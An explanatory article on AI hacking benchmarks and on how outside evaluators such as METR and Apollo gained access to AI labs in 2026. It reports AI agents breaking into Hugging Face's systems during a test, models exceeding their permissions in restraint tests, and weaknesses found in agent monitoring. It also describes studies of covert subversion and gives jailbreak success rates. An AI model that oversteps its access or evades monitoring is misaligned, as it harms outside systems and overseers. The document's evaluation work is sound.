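Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, soon added ExploitGym and ExploitBench to its index of hacking skills, because the best models were already close to the maximum score on many older tests. OpenAI used ExploitGym to promote its next models. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it a benchmark by Berkeley researchers "in collaboration with OpenAI and other frontier labs", which gives OpenAI a larger role than the ExploitGym paper does.

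OpenAI ran those tests on a version of its API that answers faster than the public one. Its models stayed within the time limits of two or six hours during the tests, but OpenAI calculated that some attempts would have exceeded them at public speeds. A customer who repeated the tests might therefore get a lower score from the same model.

Later scores are also hard to compare with the paper's. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4 per cent of the tasks in May. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives it 25.95 per cent and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5 per cent. Forkast, a news site, gives GPT-5.6 33.7 per cent with a six-hour limit, up from 15.1 per cent for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 also had six hours in Forkast's comparison, extra time can't explain Machine Heart's much higher figure. The testers may have counted any captured flag, or used different safeguards or reasoning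 settings. Without those details, readers can't rule out that a rise in score from one model to the next is partly due to a change in the test.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym. OpenAI then made a version of the benchmark to measure restraint instead of skill. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

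Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to explain how this test relates to the model's training and to the July incident. The relation to training matters because a model trained on similar situations may behave well in the test without being equally careful elsewhere. OpenAI cautions in the revised card that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

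## July to December 2026: outside evaluators inside the labs

Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and the institute is a government body. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from another evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), company laptops, office space and much the same internal access as its own risk staff. METR is a non-profit with fewer than 50 full-time employees.

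Evaluators were short of information as well as time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often let outsiders send prompts and read the answers but told them little about the model. Government institutes got more help with safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic between them gave the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their filters, details of how the safeguards fitted together, known weaknesses, and the scores the filters gave requests.

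Those scores are valuable to a tester because a blocked request alone reveals almost nothing. If a filter blocks everything above 0.5 and a rewording lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, the tester knows to continue in that direction even though both requests were blocked.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

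With black-box access, evaluators send text to a model and read what it writes, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets evaluators inspect everything the model calculates as it processes text and change those calculations to see what happens.

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, an evaluator who knows which answer to look for can calculate its probability without waiting for it to appear, using log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each token.

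On time, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's reasoning and versions without refusals or filters | Outline of the training data, the model's standing instructions, a description of its safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
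| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds technical settings and a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internal calculations and its filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and internal rules for staff | More than 20 business days |

AL1 is a demanding minimum, and the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time to meet it. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 safely. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a closed model, or more than 20 business days. But they relied on public information and may have missed confidential arrangements.

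More of one kind of access can only partly make up for a lack of another. Log-probabilities save evaluators time by reducing the number of attempts they need, but an evaluator with only three days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents.

The levels also don't cover the right to publish, so an evaluator could have full AL3 access and still be unable to tell the public anything. This matters more when evaluators examine a company's monitoring systems and incident records, as they increasingly did in 2026, because outsiders have no other way to check those.

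### What the summer's incidents changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic, whose models had also reached real systems during tests, halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them. The halt was a sensible precaution, but an outside team in the middle of a study would have lost its access without doing anything wrong.

The incidents also gave evaluators the new job of investigating what had happened. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face case but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* explains that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stayed only two days, they would have had to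 write their report without those transcripts.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. Unlike a redaction, wording softened for that reason would be invisible to readers.

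In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same "employee level" access. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it didn't specify how the reviews should work.

### Three weeks at OpenAI

METR had worked inside labs before these pledges. One of its staff members spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, in work published in March 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

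The pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood sent one researcher each, and the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

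The pilot gave deep but brief access by the standards of Charnock and colleagues. Access to a monitoring system's source code goes beyond the information about safeguards that AL2 requires. But the pilot lasted only 16 working days, four fewer than the European minimum, so two people could do at most 32 person-days of work.

The terms for publication were much stricter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, unlike in some of their earlier work. The risk that a full report might help an attacker was a good reason to keep the details secret, but not to hide whether OpenAI had removed anything. METR and Redwood said they expected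 more transparency in future.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's placement on 15 October. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture (technical design) of Anthropic's models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted information.

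UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This may be more useful than a large archive of documents, because employees can point out which documents matter or mention problems that nobody wrote down.

Excluding model architecture could limit the evaluators' work. For example, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out would make the model harder to monitor. Evaluators might notice this in tests but would have trouble explaining it without knowing about the design.

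Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, whose laboratory troubleshooting test Anthropic used in 2025, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards.

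The tiers let Anthropic get to know an evaluator before trusting it with sensitive information. Because Anthropic decides who moves up, evaluators in the lowest tier have the same reason as the labs' contractors to be tactful.

METR's history suggests that an evaluator can criticise a lab without losing access. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support it. Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that, for the review, Anthropic had given METR five passages redacted from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more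 access than it gave any other evaluator. But METR is well known, and refusing to work with it would have attracted attention, so a smaller organisation couldn't count on the same treatment.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors under the new pledges. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their work as independent evaluation of the models' alignment, the company's safeguards and its monitoring.

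METR will carry out two assessments connected with OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, one on alignment and one on monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. This appears to be white-box access to a closed model, which Charnock and colleagues could not find an example of ten months earlier. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so it will be partly a supplier to the team it examines.

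Apollo has published the most detailed terms. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally;
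- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, versions from different points in training, relevant training data, and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. Four months is more than 80 working days, about four times the European minimum. If all six people work full time, Apollo will do roughly 16 times as much work as the two researchers did in the summer.

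Even so, the third claim will be hard to establish. Evaluators can search OpenAI's records for attempts at subversion, but finding none is reassuring only if the records are complete. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to ask for missing transcripts, so Apollo should check the records for gaps before relying on them.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps Apollo from reporting rumours as findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

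| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Broad summary; OpenAI can redact, and the evaluators can't independently disclose it |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, without model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
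| SecureBio at Anthropic, autumn | One chapter of a risk report | Limited to the review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain their effect |

### Talking to employees

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow assignments and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, where staff write to one another. When contacted by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance,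 Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Those are fair points about a pilot, and Slack messages may contain personal and commercial information unrelated to safety. But an employee is unlikely to report a problem that managers have ignored if the evaluator has to tell the company first.

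OpenAI's dismissal of three employees that autumn made this concern more serious. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and frightened employees will tell an evaluator less even if the company has done nothing improper.

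### Who controls the findings

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks, and a week later it announced METR's terms.

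Both companies partly disputed this description. Anthropic said it was not accurate for all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. These terms are better than those of its summer pilot.

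The companies mainly fear that an evaluator will take valuable information to a rival. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols include rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Charnock and colleagues consider the risk real because someone who works with several developers may unintentionally pass on know-how. METR is the obvious example of an evaluator that works with several developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI both let it in within five weeks.

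Evaluators also have to keep what they learn safe from outside attackers. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and in a separate incident attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Labs therefore have some reason to insist that evaluators use lab laptops and work in lab offices, which protects secrets without restricting what evaluators may conclude.

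Deciding what to redact is harder when the confidential information is itself evidence of a risk. For example, if a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its developer, the evaluator needs to describe the method well enough for readers to judge the danger, but the company may consider it valuable intellectual property. Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo handle this reasonably well, because the evaluators can explain how a redaction affects readers' ability to assess the evaluators' conclusions.

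Companies also have some influence over timing. In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such a delay when they report a software flaw. A delay is less justified when the finding is that a company's safety argument is weak, and even a few weeks could push publication past the model's release.

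Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum conditions of their own. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The signatories can't enforce these conditions, but evaluators can now cite the letter when they refuse poor terms, and labs that want credible reviewers have only a few organisations to choose from.

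### Six people and a whole lab

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell said banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and work with decades of established practice. He expects METR's six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also having to design their own tests. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was far more positive and called the arrangement the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

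Krell is right about coverage, but a small team can still find real problems, as two people did at OpenAI in three weeks. Team size matters most when the team finds nothing. Six people who examine a tenth of a company's systems and find no faults have provided little evidence about the other nine-tenths, so they need to state clearly in their report what they examined.

METR could not easily send many more people. The six are at least 12 per cent of its full-time staff, and it has also promised OpenAI two assessments. Money is less of a constraint than it was. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But hiring and training people who can do this work takes time, and many of them could presumably earn more at the labs.

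More staff wouldn't solve every problem. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results get less reliable as tests move from a single model to groups of agents, because there are more sources of variation. An embedded evaluator has an advantage here, since records of how a company's staff use a model are better evidence about real use than an artificial test.

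### Who pays

METR doesn't accept payment from AI labs for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. This is a good compromise because a lab can't threaten METR's salaries, though it could still withdraw the access that much of METR's work depends on.

In September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and that Anthropic would pay for the work. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Until then, Faculty's position resembles that of the evaluation contractors labs have used for years, except that its staff will see more.

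Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator's independence also depends on whether an unfavourable report would make its business "dry up". One proposed solution is for the government to license evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, includes such a system, and California's governor signed two related bills in September. Licensing would let someone other than the labs decide who is qualified, but an evaluator that a lab both chooses and pays would still have a reason to please that lab.

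### Public tests without an invitation

An evaluator can avoid much of this by paying for its own tests of models that are already on sale. Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, does this for its public record of safety results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models by December 2026. The company writes the tests, runs them on new releases and publishes every result, so developers can't keep poor scores out of the record.

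Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. On the chemical test, 1.4 per cent of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at the lower rate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

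Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, which have paid participants over $1 million in prizes. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, trying a wider range of approaches than a few embedded researchers could. They succeeded in 2.8 per cent of attempts, and about a quarter of participants succeeded at least once.

In Charnock and colleagues' terms, however, such tests need no access before release, so they have the usual limits of work on public models. They're best at measuring safeguards, which are best tested in the finished product. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, as Anthropic does with some of its own tests, so outsiders can't check their quality.

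Gray Swan pays for the public tests, but it isn't fully independent of the labs because it also works for them. When it raised $40 million in May 2026, Gray Swan (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services and said that 11 recent system cards cited its work. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also led OpenAI's safety panel in late 2025 (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). When Gray Swan publishes a better score for OpenAI's model than for Google's, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's safeguards did better on the test, but readers should still know about the connection. Another evaluator could check the ranking by attacking both models with its own questions.
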